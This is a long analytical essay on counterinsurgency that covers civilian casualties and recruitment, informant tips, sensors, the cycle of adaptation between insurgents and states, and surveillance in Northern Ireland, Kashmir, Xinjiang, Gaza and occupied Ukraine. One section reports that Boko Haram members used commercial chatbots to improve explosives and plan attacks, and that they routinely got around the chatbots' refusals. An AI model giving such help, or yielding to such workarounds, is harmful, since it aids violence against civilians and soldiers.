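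Some of the best evidence comes from the bombing of South Vietnam, which Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin examined in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). American planners used a computer to combine the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded the score to a grade. Hamlets with worse grades received more bombs. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could get different grades, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a hamlet had a Vietcong guerrilla squad by about 27 percentage points.

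*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) tracks weekly attacks in 104 Iraqi districts from February 2004 to February 2009 and draws on media, hospital and morgue reports of more than 59,000 civilian deaths. Attacks on the Coalition increased after Coalition forces killed civilians and decreased after insurgents did. The reaction depended on local politics. Attacks did not drop after insurgent killings in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, or rise after Coalition killings in mixed areas.

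In Condra and Shapiro's 2010 version, the effect lasted less than four weeks. Such a short effect suggests that neighbours stopped passing on information for a while, rather than that angry relatives became fighters. In terms of the model, it seems to be better evidence that the killings lowered µ than that θ was high.

In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) found that civilian casualties in Afghanistan had no short-run effect on violence but were followed by more violence in the same area over the longer run, which fits recruitment or revenge. They found no similar reaction in Iraq. Shapiro said in a talk reported by the broadcaster RFE/RL that avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians meant one fewer attack in an average Afghan district over the next six weeks. This is not an estimate of θ, since one recruit can mount many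 attacks or none.

Two other studies of Iraq support the same conclusion. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) compared matched incidents around Baghdad between 2004 and early 2006, and concluded that after one side used indiscriminate violence, civilians supported the other. Hanson and Schmidt (2007), in *The Impact of Coalition Offensive Operations on the Iraqi Insurgency*, estimated that two additional offensives led to the death of one more Coalition soldier later on. Hanson and Schmidt's evidence is weaker, because commanders may have launched offensives where they already expected trouble.

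The best-known contrary finding comes from Chechnya. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Jason Lyall matched villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that were not shelled. He argued that much of the shelling was close to random. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. The study is as careful as those from Iraq, so its finding is hard to dismiss. However, it measures attacks from particular villages, so it might miss attacks by fighters who left a ruined village and joined the insurgency elsewhere.

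One way to reconcile Chechnya with Vietnam is to drop the assumption that recruitment rises linearly with civilian harm. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) lets recruitment level off, or rise and then fall as people flee, submit or turn against the insurgents. Suppose µ is 0.3. If the state strikes 1,000 times, it removes 300 insurgents and harms 700 civilians, and if 700 people then join, the insurgency grows by 400. If the state strikes 10,000 times, it removes 3,000 insurgents and harms 7,000 civilians, but if the survivors are so terrified that only 1,500 people join, the insurgency shrinks by 1,500.

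With recruitment curves like this, the model can have up to three points of balance instead of one, so the same state might contain a small insurgency or face a large one depending on how the war began. More firepower can even make the state lose. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki also assume that civilian harm disappears when the insurgents do. This assumption removes the accuracy threshold if nobody joins for other reasons, but it favours the state, because in reality the state can keep raiding the wrong houses after most insurgents have gone.

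Brutality has therefore sometimes worked, and *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*, in International Security, goes further, arguing that states can succeed without reforms that address popular grievances. The equations include the numbers of insurgents and soldiers but give no value to the 7,000 civilians, whom a government that claims to protect its people must take into account.

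### Recruits who would have come anyway

Many people join insurgencies for reasons such as ideology, money or pressure from neighbours, and better targeting does not stop them. Weaver's *The Role of Influence Operations in a Counterinsurgency Battle* adds such recruits to the model, using mostly notional figures for a place like Afghanistan around 2009. In her example, the insurgency has 200,000 supporters and one in every 1,000 joins each week regardless of civilian deaths, which adds 200 recruits a week.

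Army size matters again when some people join the insurgency for reasons unrelated to the strikes. If 300 such people join each year, µ is 0.6 and θ is 1, a thousand strikes a year remove 600 insurgents and create 400, so the insurgency grows by 100. Two thousand strikes would shrink it by 100. More force helps here only because µ is above the threshold of 0.5.

Weaver also roughly estimates µ for Afghanistan. About 3,000 Taliban and 2,000 civilians died each year, so she puts µ at 0.6, the Taliban share of those deaths. Estimates of Taliban deaths ran as high as 9,000, which would give 0.82. Leaving aside people who joined for other reasons, the insurgency would have shrunk only if θ was below 1.5 with the lower µ, or below 4.5 with the higher one. The Taliban probably killed many of the 2,000 civilians, in which case the Coalition's µ was higher than either estimate. Because µ is so uncertain,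 the model is more useful for understanding a war than for predicting who will win it.

### Why civilians' tips matter

Civilians often know who the insurgents are. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) uses declassified weekly counts of the tips that Iraqi and Coalition forces received in 13 provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. For each civilian that Coalition forces killed, a province supplied about 0.8 fewer tips the following week, compared with about 0.5 more for each civilian that insurgents killed.

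Shaver and Shapiro estimate that Coalition forces in Iraq lost 0.8 tips for each civilian they killed and gained 0.5 for each civilian insurgents killed. An average province supplied roughly 20 tips a week, so if the effect is proportional, Coalition forces that killed ten civilians in a week would lose eight tips. The estimates rely on chance in who gets hit during a fight, and Shaver and Shapiro checked that tips had not already changed before the deaths. The difference between the two effects could be a coincidence, but there is good reason to expect it, because staying silent was safe, whereas insurgents would almost certainly torture and kill an informer they discovered. Wright, Condra and colleagues found in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* that civilians in Afghanistan also gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed them.

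These studies count tips but don't assess their quality, so they show that harming civilians reduces the supply of information, but not how much it lowers µ. The tips were valuable, and the programme that collected them supplied 80% of one Coalition counterintelligence unit's human intelligence and led to all of its operations. In a War on the Rocks review of *Small Wars, Big Data*, an American officer compared two of his deployments in Afghanistan. On one, civilians could pass on information only by walking up to the base in daylight, and his unit "worked hard but aimlessly". On the other, his unit concentrated on getting tips and captured financiers and forgers.

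Insurgents can also disrupt tip lines. Iraq's lines received more than 5,000 calls a day, and three out of four were harassment or death threats, some apparently made to keep the lines busy. In Afghanistan, the Taliban ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not call the army, and destroyed some of the towers.

The Taliban had reason to worry about phones. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile coverage expanded. They attribute this to tips, which are safer to give by phone than at a police station. But coverage also gave the Coalition more calls to intercept, and the fall in violence does not show whether tips or interception mattered more. Phones can also help insurgents. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found in 2013 that violence was more likely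 in parts of Africa with mobile coverage, perhaps because it made organising easier. Coverage may help the state only where people are willing to call in tips and the state has a force that can respond.

### Can sensors replace tips?

An army can also lose tips by losing contact with civilians. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Isaiah Wilson examined 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. States won about 80% of them before the First World War but only about 40% afterwards. Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. Armies on foot had to get food from the villages they passed, and learned who lived there. Armies in vehicles brought supplies with them, so they had less contact with villagers. Nationalism and foreign aid to insurgents also grew in the 20th century, so vehicles are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

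Replacing patrols with cameras could repeat this mistake, but cameras, unlike trucks, at least collect information. They also have an advantage over informers. If a strike kills the wrong family, the neighbours may stop calling, which lowers µ just as recruitment rises, but the cameras keep recording. A state that relies on sensors therefore partly avoids the spiral in which harm worsens intelligence and worse intelligence causes more harm.

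More sensors do not raise µ if nobody has time to study what they record. Kress describes a mathematical study which concluded that intelligence agencies should spend more on analysis and less on collection, to shorten the queue of unread material. AI should help most with this queue.

No published study measures whether sensors can make up for lost tips. Sensors are probably better at finding a known suspect than at identifying an unknown one, while a neighbour may be able to name that person. But neighbours can lie, and some use tips to get rid of rivals.

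Sensors may do more good by checking tips than by replacing them. Suppose half of all tips are true, and phone records support 90% of the true ones but only 10% of the false ones. If the state acts only on tips the records support, µ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The insurgency then shrinks if each mistake creates fewer than nine recruits, whereas without the records each mistake would have to create fewer than one.

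## Does adaptation cancel each side's gains?

Adaptation often cancels a particular gain, but it usually also hampers the side that adapts. For example, if a state checks tips against phone records, its intelligence becomes more accurate until the insurgents use their phones less. The records are then less useful, but the insurgents also find it harder to coordinate. The state's overall gain depends on how long the insurgents took to change, how much the change hampered them, and how soon the state finds another source.

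### Why a lead disappears

Using a new measure reveals it to the opponent. Insurgents see an army's armoured vehicles when they attack them, and soldiers can learn a bomb's design once they recover one intact.

Suppose that 40% of a group's attacks succeed. A new measure cuts the rate to 20%, but the insurgents find a way round it after *a* months, and the rate returns to 40% until the state introduces its next measure. If the state introduces one every *s* months, and *a* is no larger than *s*, the average success rate is

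40% − 20% × a/s

| Months between new measures (s) | Months the insurgents need to adapt (a) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 37% |
| 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 9 | 6 | 27% |
| 6 | 6 | 20% |

The state's new measures keep the rate below 40% for part of the year. If the state stopped introducing them, the rate would stay at 40% all year, and it would go higher if the insurgents kept improving. An observer who checked the rate just before each new measure would find 40% every time and might conclude that the spending had achieved nothing.

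### Roadside bombs in Afghanistan

The best data on this cycle come from the war in Afghanistan. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) uses declassified American military records to test whether roadside bombs became less effective as the Coalition spent more on stopping them. The records cover 94,679 events between January 2006 and November 2014: 36,681 explosions, 43,420 planted bombs that troops found and cleared, and 14,578 discoveries of stored bombs or materials. Of the planted bombs, 46% exploded.

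During this period the United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on research and development against the bombs. It spent $2.3 billion on jammers alone, but the insurgents changed their bombs so the jammers no longer stopped them. When the Coalition sent many detectors, the Taliban made bombs that the detectors tended to miss, and in 2010 the Coalition sent a different kind.

Trebbi and colleagues looked for a trend in the chance that a bomb exploded, adjusting for place and month of the year. The month matters because the share that exploded fell every winter, when most full-time fighters, including the best bomb-makers, left for Pakistan. One statistical method found no significant trend. Another found a slight rise, equivalent to going from 37% to 40% over eight years.

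About 30% of the explosions that hit Coalition forces killed or injured someone, and this share did not fall over time either, despite the new armoured vehicles. The casualty rate for all forces together went up, mostly because Afghan troops were replacing foreign ones. Explosions caused casualties about 75% of the time in Afghan army units without Coalition support and about 50% in units with it. Trebbi and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2020.

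Trebbi and colleagues think the bombs would probably have become more effective without this spending. They cannot confirm this, because there was no comparable war in which the Coalition stopped innovating, and no complete record of which equipment went where. The records may also hide some progress, because troops never learned of some explosions, especially those that hurt nobody. If reporting improved over the years, as Trebbi and colleagues expect, the later records would contain a larger share of the explosions, which could mask a real fall in the rate.

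How could the Taliban keep up with an opponent that was so much richer? Trebbi and colleagues offer a model in which each side learns from the other's technology:

Aₜ = αAₜ₋₁ + γDₜ₋₁ + new investment by the insurgents

Dₜ = αDₜ₋₁ + ρAₜ₋₁ + new investment by the state

An attack succeeds with probability A/(A + D), where A is the insurgents' ability to attack and D is the state's ability to defend. A share α of last period's ability survives. The insurgents learn γ from each unit of the state's ability, and the state learns ρ from each unit of theirs.

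A rich state gives its opponent a lot to learn from. If the state has ten times the insurgents' resources, the insurgents have ten units of technology to study for each unit of their own, while the state has only a tenth of a unit. The two sides benefit equally, in proportion to their size, only if the state learns 100 times as much from each unit it studies. In a two-period version of the model, this is the condition for the success rate to stay constant:

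ρ/γ = (state's resources / insurgents' resources)²

If the state learns less than this, it has a reason to hold back at first, because whatever it uses early will help the insurgents later. An army might save a new jammer for an important operation instead of issuing it to every patrol.

The model explains these incentives better than the actual success rate of bombs. If both sides spend all their resources and the success rate is constant, that rate equals the insurgents' share of the two sides' combined resources. If the state had ten times the insurgents' resources, about 9% of bombs would explode, far below the 46% in Afghanistan.

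Protection against the bombs also caused problems that a detonation rate does not measure. Troops who were supposed to protect villagers had to stay inside huge armoured vehicles, and sometimes drove through farmers' fields to avoid the roads, according to War on the Rocks. In Baghdad, the army divided neighbourhoods with concrete walls 12 feet high. If contact with civilians produces tips, as Lyall and Wilson's work on mechanised armies suggests, the bombs could damage the Coalition's intelligence even when they killed no one.

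### How fast attacks follow one another

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, measured adaptation by the time between attacks. They listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one Coalition soldier in each province of Afghanistan and Iraq, and found that the gaps between these days tended to shrink according to

τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ

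Here τ₁ is the first gap, τₙ is the nth gap, and b is the speed of escalation. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the tenth gap is 32 days and the hundredth is 10 days. If b is zero, the gaps stay the same, and if b is negative, they get longer.

The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Johnson and colleagues treat each change in the insurgents' lead over the army as a coin toss, where heads moves the insurgents one step further ahead and tails moves them one step back. After n tosses, a typical lead is about √n steps. If fatal attacks become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the gaps between them shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so b is 0.5. If the army never responded, the lead would grow with every step and b would be 1. If the army matched each advance at once, b would be close to zero.

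The provinces' values were scattered around 0.5. About half of all provinces had too few fatal days to measure. This also fits the coin-toss explanation, under which the army should be ahead about half the time, but the support is fairly weak because many of those provinces may have been quiet simply because few insurgents lived there.

Johnson and colleagues also found that escalation was fastest where the first gap was longest:

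b = 0.91 × log₁₀τ₁ − 1.25

They use this to predict later attacks from only the first two fatal days. The formula implies that, however slowly the killing began, every province reaches roughly the same pace of one fatal day every 24 days at about the thirteenth gap between fatal days. Part of this regularity may come from the method, because the same fitted line supplies both τ₁ and b, so a line that starts too high will also fall too steeply.

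Escalation did not always continue. In Iraq, the gaps between fatal days began to lengthen around the time of the 2007 American troop surge. In Afghanistan, later fatal days tended to come somewhat after the predicted dates, which Johnson and colleagues take as a sign that the army was getting better at disrupting attacks. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) published a version in *Science* that extended the analysis to terrorist groups worldwide.

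In Afghanistan, fatal days became more frequent until at least 2010, while the chance that any one bomb exploded hardly changed after 2006. The simplest explanation for both findings is that the insurgents planted more bombs. The Coalition's countermeasures may have kept each bomb from becoming more dangerous without stopping the insurgents from planting more of them. The Coalition also sent more soldiers, which gave the insurgents more targets. Johnson and colleagues doubt that troop increases explain the overall pattern, because the escalation followed such different timetables across provinces.

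Both studies examine insurgencies that lasted for years. A group that fails to adapt may disappear before researchers have enough data to study it, so the Taliban probably adapted better than insurgents generally do.

### When both sides invest more

One side can gain an advantage even when both keep spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growing investment by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

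Their clearest example concerns unknown flaws in software. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is, on average,

E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
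| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once both sides find more than half of the flaws, the defender has repaired so many that further effort by both leaves the attacker with fewer. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws more often, which helps the defender.

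Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A point that the defender covers fully is nearly useless to the attacker.
- With enough money, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find points with little cover.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it gets through anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If ten missiles face ten interceptors that each work 80% of the time, two missiles get through on average. If 100 missiles face 100 interceptors, 20 get through. Adding interceptors cannot completely shield a ship, partly because they would interfere with one another, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover around a target and coordinate. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible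 but far from certain.

### When do sensors close gaps?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions help show where sensors can work, though they do not discuss surveillance. Suppose a city has 100 ways in, and the state watches some of them and catches anyone who uses a watched one. A group of insurgents checks ten at random and uses any that the state is not watching.

| Ways in that the state watches | Chance that the group finds an unwatched one |
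|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% |
| 90 | 67% |
| 99 | 10% |
| 100 | 0% |

The first 50 sensors barely reduce this group's chances, while the last ten reduce them by twice as much as the 40 before them. A state that stops at 90% coverage has therefore paid for most of the system but gets only a third of the benefit. This is one reason to guard a few places completely before watching a large area thinly, although thin coverage can still help catch careless people or investigate an attack afterwards.

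Even complete coverage works only if the police act on it. If the state catches only half the people it sees, a group that tries to enter a fully watched city still has a 50% chance of getting in.

New gaps also open. A small drone can fly over every checkpoint, a new messaging app adds a channel, and a new sensor gives insurgents another system to attack. If the state watches 90 of the 100 ways in, and each year it covers ten more while ten new ones appear, its costs rise every year and ten gaps remain open. Sensors are therefore most likely to close gaps in places that have few entrances and rarely gain new ones, such as an airliner cabin. A whole country, with its borders, phones, roads and markets, is much harder to cover completely.

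The model has only one round, so it leaves out learning. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold over several rounds but have not examined this in depth. Insurgents who live in a city have years to learn which cameras work, so they will probably find the remaining gaps faster than a group that searches at random.

### AI inside an insurgency

Insurgents can now get some of their ideas for adapting from a chatbot. On 10 July 2026 the University of Cambridge published Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency based in north-eastern Nigeria, titled *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members from both main factions, one of which, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), is aligned with the Islamic State. The interviews took place in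 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, according to the former members, the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after attacks. They described using the chatbots to make more powerful explosives, make better use of captured weapons, and review what had gone wrong. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, and had learned with the help of AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Small Wars Journal also lists logistics and operational security among the uses. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but trained users said they could usually get around this.

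Both factions set up specialist AI units. Foreign jihadists held training sessions for ISWAP between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. They also supplied laptops and helped with accounts. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and had to send questions to a commander or the AI unit.

This arrangement gives the leaders control and preserves knowledge when a member dies, but it also gives the group more to hide. The AI companies have the group's questions and account details, someone abroad helps with the subscriptions, and the state can capture the laptops. Shapiro's dilemma between control and secrecy therefore also applies to chatbots.

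The evidence shows that the factions used AI routinely, but not how much it helped them. Juelich did not measure AI's effect on their capabilities, and does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members may exaggerate, or may credit AI with lessons the group would have learned anyway, such as the need to reconsider its approach after losing 60 of 200 men.

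Attacks by ISWAP rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. The timing fits Juelich's account, but ISWAP also changed in other ways. It learned to use drones, night assaults on foot and feints to overrun army bases, according to AllAfrica's *Boko Haram Is Back, and Nigeria's IDP Return Policy Is in Trouble*. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which seems a fair description of what the former members reported.

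### Drones, and an army that caught up

Drones have spread more widely. Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025. Recorded drone strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025.

The 565 groups include national armies and criminal networks as well as insurgents, and a group was counted after a single attack. About four in five of the strikes recorded since 2018 come from a war between two states, Russia and Ukraine. The count is therefore good evidence that many groups can obtain a drone, but it is little help in estimating how many can keep up a drone campaign.

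In civil wars, each drone strike tends to kill more people. Sudan, Myanmar and Syria together account for 30% of all drone-strike deaths, although the great majority of strikes took place elsewhere. These figures include strikes by both the armies and their opponents.

In Myanmar, insurgents gained a lead in drones but later lost it. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups began arming cheap commercial drones, which gave them a form of air power for the first time. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armed groups used large numbers of these drones in an offensive that overran scores of army posts in the north-east. The army had jets and helicopters but had largely neglected small drones.

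The army then bought drones and jammers in bulk, many of them from China, and created specialist drone units. By late 2025 it was using drones on a large scale and had retaken several towns it had lost. The resistance found parts harder to buy because China had tightened its export controls and pressured groups near the border. Drones were only part of the army's recovery. It also had tens of thousands of new conscripts and continued its air strikes, and China persuaded some of its opponents to stop fighting.

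A temporary advantage can still have lasting effects if the side that holds it uses it in time. During its two or three years in the lead, the resistance captured weapons and territory, and the army did not recover all of the territory when it caught up.

### Who adapts faster?

Insurgents can often change first, because a commander can try a new tactic without a budget request or a legal review. They also copy one another. According to Trebbi and colleagues, the IRA passed its knowledge of bombs and mortars to armed groups in Colombia, Spain and the Palestinian territories. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is now spreading through similar jihadist networks. However, insurgents do not innovate constantly. The IRA kept using one component for years because the security forces found it hard to trace.

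States are usually slower to start than insurgents but can do far more once they have decided to act. The American Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. A state under threat can move much faster than that. Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine drew on more than 500 domestic manufacturers and may have been able to make as many as five million drones in 2025. No insurgency hiding among civilians could build an industry of that size.

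AI reduces a technological advantage that states might have expected to keep over insurgents. Insurgents can download open models just as governments can, and anyone can remove the safeguards, as Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out. The best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Better safeguards on closed models may therefore delay insurgents by only months.

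In practice the delay will often be longer. The largest open models need expensive hardware and steady electricity, which a group in the bush may not have, and the smaller models that run on a laptop are less capable. But a group might accept a weaker model to avoid sending its questions to a foreign company.

A good model is also much more useful to someone who has good data. A state can combine it with phone records, camera feeds and satellite images, then send a police unit or a drone to act on the result. Ukraine's GIS Arta system, which connects observers to artillery, cut the time between finding a target and firing at it from about 20 minutes to less than one. Insurgents could run similar software, but they would have far fewer sensors and guns to connect to it. AI therefore probably helps insurgents most with planning, repairs and training, for which they need little data of their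 own, and helps states most with searching.

If AI speeds up both sides equally, neither may gain. In the example where attacks succeed 40% of the time, a state that introduces a new measure every 18 months, against insurgents who take six months to adapt, lowers the average success rate to 33%. If AI halves both times, the average is still 33%, but the state must pay for twice as many new measures. If only the state speeds up, the average falls to 27%, and if only the insurgents do, it rises to 37%.

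## What has happened where states tried to watch everyone?

No state has clearly ended an insurgency by monitoring alone. Among the six places compared here, violence fell most sharply in Xinjiang, but China also detained perhaps a million people there. Northern Ireland's insurgency ended with a negotiated settlement. Insurgents have kept attacking in Kashmir and Russian-occupied Ukraine, and Hamas broke through the Gaza border fence despite its many sensors. Iran's government survived a mass uprising in January 2026 mainly by shooting protesters.

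### Northern Ireland

The Troubles in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people between the late 1960s and 1998, in a population of about 1.5 million. British soldiers compiled files by questioning people at checkpoints and searching homes. By one estimate from the 1970s, army records covered more than a third of the population. Soldiers could later check number plates against a computer, and from the mid-1980s hilltop watchtowers overlooked the roads of South Armagh, an IRA stronghold on the Irish border.

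Most of the fall in violence came before the towers were built. The conflict killed about 480 people in 1972 and 110 in 1977, then between 55 and 125 every year until 1993, so the violence was contained for more than 15 years but did not end.

Detention without trial probably increased the violence. The authorities interned almost 2,000 people between 1971 and 1975, often on outdated intelligence. About 30 people died in the conflict in 1971 before internment began that August, and about 140 died in the rest of the year. Violence was already rising, so internment was not the only cause.

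Britain had agents at senior levels of the IRA. One of them, code-named Stakeknife, worked in the unit that hunted informers. Operation Kenova, a police inquiry, concluded in 2024 that his activities had probably led to more deaths than they prevented, because the state let some murders go ahead to protect him.

Historians disagree about how much this penetration achieved. William Matchett, a former police intelligence officer, argues in *Secret Victory* that it forced the IRA to make peace. Thomas Leahy replies in *The Intelligence War against the IRA* that rural units stayed hard to penetrate and that the IRA stopped for political reasons. IRA snipers killed nine soldiers and police officers in and around South Armagh during the 1990s despite the towers, which supports Leahy's view. But intelligence may still have helped convince the IRA's leaders that they could not win, which is how Szechtman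 expects containment to lead to compromise.

The IRA called a ceasefire in 1994, broke it in 1996 and renewed it in 1997. The 1998 settlement shared power between unionists and nationalists and released prisoners early. The IRA gave up its weapons in 2005, though small splinter groups remain. Monitoring continued throughout. Deaths fell from about 90 in 1993 to fewer than ten in 1995, the first full year of the ceasefire. The IRA's decision to stop explains such a sudden drop much more easily than better intelligence does.

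### Kashmir

India has fought an insurgency in its part of Kashmir since 1989. It uses checkpoints, phone interception, cameras and background checks, backed by several hundred thousand soldiers and police. In August 2019 it revoked the region's autonomy, detained thousands of people and cut off phones and the internet, and it did not restore high-speed mobile internet for 18 months.

Deaths in the conflict fell from about 4,000 in 2001 to 127 in 2024, according to the South Asia Terrorism Portal, an Indian database. About 200 local men joined the insurgents in 2018 and fewer than ten in 2024, according to official figures, and the head of the Indian army reported only two in 2025.

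On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians, nearly all of them Hindu tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam. No security forces were stationed there. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two countries fought for four days in May. Indian forces took more than three months to find and kill the three men they held responsible, whom India identified as Pakistani.

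The attack shows that a few fighters from outside can carry out a massacre with little local support, though monitoring may still have reduced local recruitment. Early in 2025, officials estimated that 59 of the 76 active insurgents were foreign. Foreign fighters have no local phone history or school friends for the police to trace, and they can retreat to forests with few cameras.

In another case that autumn, surveillance did lead police to a plot. They used camera footage to identify men who had put up militant posters near Srinagar, and from them traced a cleric, then a group of doctors and about 2,900 kilograms of explosives and bomb-making material near Delhi. The doctors had seemed unlikely suspects, so a search of the whole population might well have missed them. Starting from known suspects worked better, but before the police had caught everyone, a member of the group blew up a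 car near Delhi's Red Fort, killing more than a dozen people.

Much else could explain the decline. India fenced most of the line dividing Kashmir, killed about 200 insurgents a year between 2018 and 2022, and held people without trial. Pakistan came under international pressure over terrorist financing and renewed a border ceasefire in 2021. Young men deciding whether to join would have known that recruits often died within months, which may have deterred them more than surveillance did.

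### Xinjiang

In the Xinjiang region of north-western China, the state wants to suppress separatism and militancy among the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of about 12 million. Attacks and clashes killed hundreds of people in 2013 and 2014. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, far outside the region.

From 2016 the authorities built thousands of small police stations and a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines checkpoint records, camera images, phone data and reports by officials who visit people's homes. Human Rights Watch examined the police app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

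According to a leaked document, the system listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of the people listed were detained almost at once.

Researchers estimate that the camps in Xinjiang held a million people or more. China disputes such figures and says the camps were vocational schools whose last students graduated in 2019. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Official statistics show that prosecutors in Xinjiang charged more than 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021, which suggests that many people went to prison instead.

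Few attacks have been reported since February 2017, when men with knives killed five people in Pishan county. Censorship could hide small incidents, and outsiders can rarely investigate freely. But a bombing campaign would be hard to conceal for nine years, so the decline is probably real. However, attacks had already become less frequent by 2016, before most of the new system was running.

China claimed in 2019 that it had arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Even if all of them were insurgents and were among a million detainees, 98.7% of the detainees were not insurgents. The system may have been inaccurate by any normal standard but still caught most of the people who might have attacked.

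It also helped that the authorities collected passports and neighbouring governments cooperated with China. Several thousand Uyghur militants had already left for Syria, where the new government began absorbing them into its army in 2025. China has suppressed the violence at home, but some of the militants are still armed abroad.

### Gaza

Israel watched Gaza from outside after withdrawing its settlers and soldiers in 2005. Hamas governed the territory from 2007. In December 2021 Israel finished a 65-kilometre barrier. It cost about $1.1 billion and had cameras, radar, remote-controlled guns and underground sensors to detect tunnels. Israel also intercepted phone calls and flew drones overhead.

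On 7 October 2023 thousands of Hamas fighters and other attackers crossed the barrier at dozens of points. Drones dropped explosives on communication towers and remote-controlled guns, which left commanders unable to see much of the border. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

Israel had collected many warnings. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages, code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched it, but a colonel thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. Soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported unusual training. The night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed dozens of Israeli SIM cards becoming active in Gaza.

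Of the five steps from sensing activity to acting on it, sensing worked, but verification and action failed. Senior officers believed that Hamas wanted calm, so they found a harmless explanation for each warning. According to The New York Times, Unit 8200 had also stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year earlier because it judged this a waste of effort.

The barrier made it easy for the army to keep few soldiers on the border. It had stopped most small raids and made tunnelling much harder, but too few troops were nearby when Hamas broke through in many places at once. A cheaper fence with more soldiers behind it might have done better, but this is hard to know, since the army would also have had to take the warnings seriously enough to keep the soldiers there on a holiday.

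Israel then invaded Gaza, using tools such as Lavender to choose targets. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. Israel disputes the ministry's figures and says it killed more than 20,000 fighters. In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. When a ceasefire began that October, Hamas gunmen returned to the streets of the areas Israeli troops had left.

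Before the war, Israel could see and hear much of what happened in Gaza but could not send a policeman to search a house, so that period is a poor test of what monitoring can do for a state that controls the ground. After the invasion, Israel had troops in Gaza as well as sensors, but two years of extremely destructive war did not eliminate Hamas.

### Russian-occupied Ukraine

Russia uses its control of the ground in occupied parts of Ukraine to inspect people individually. After the 2022 invasion it put civilians through "filtration", in which officials photographed and fingerprinted them, copied data from their phones, and questioned them about their politics and relatives. Some officials made men undress to check for tattoos or marks left by a rifle. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab identified 21 sites in the Donetsk region that were part of this system.

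Russia kept checking phones at checkpoints after filtration. It has also made daily life difficult for anyone without a Russian passport, and in 2025 it ordered Ukrainians without Russian papers to legalise their status or leave. UN investigators have documented widespread torture of detained civilians.

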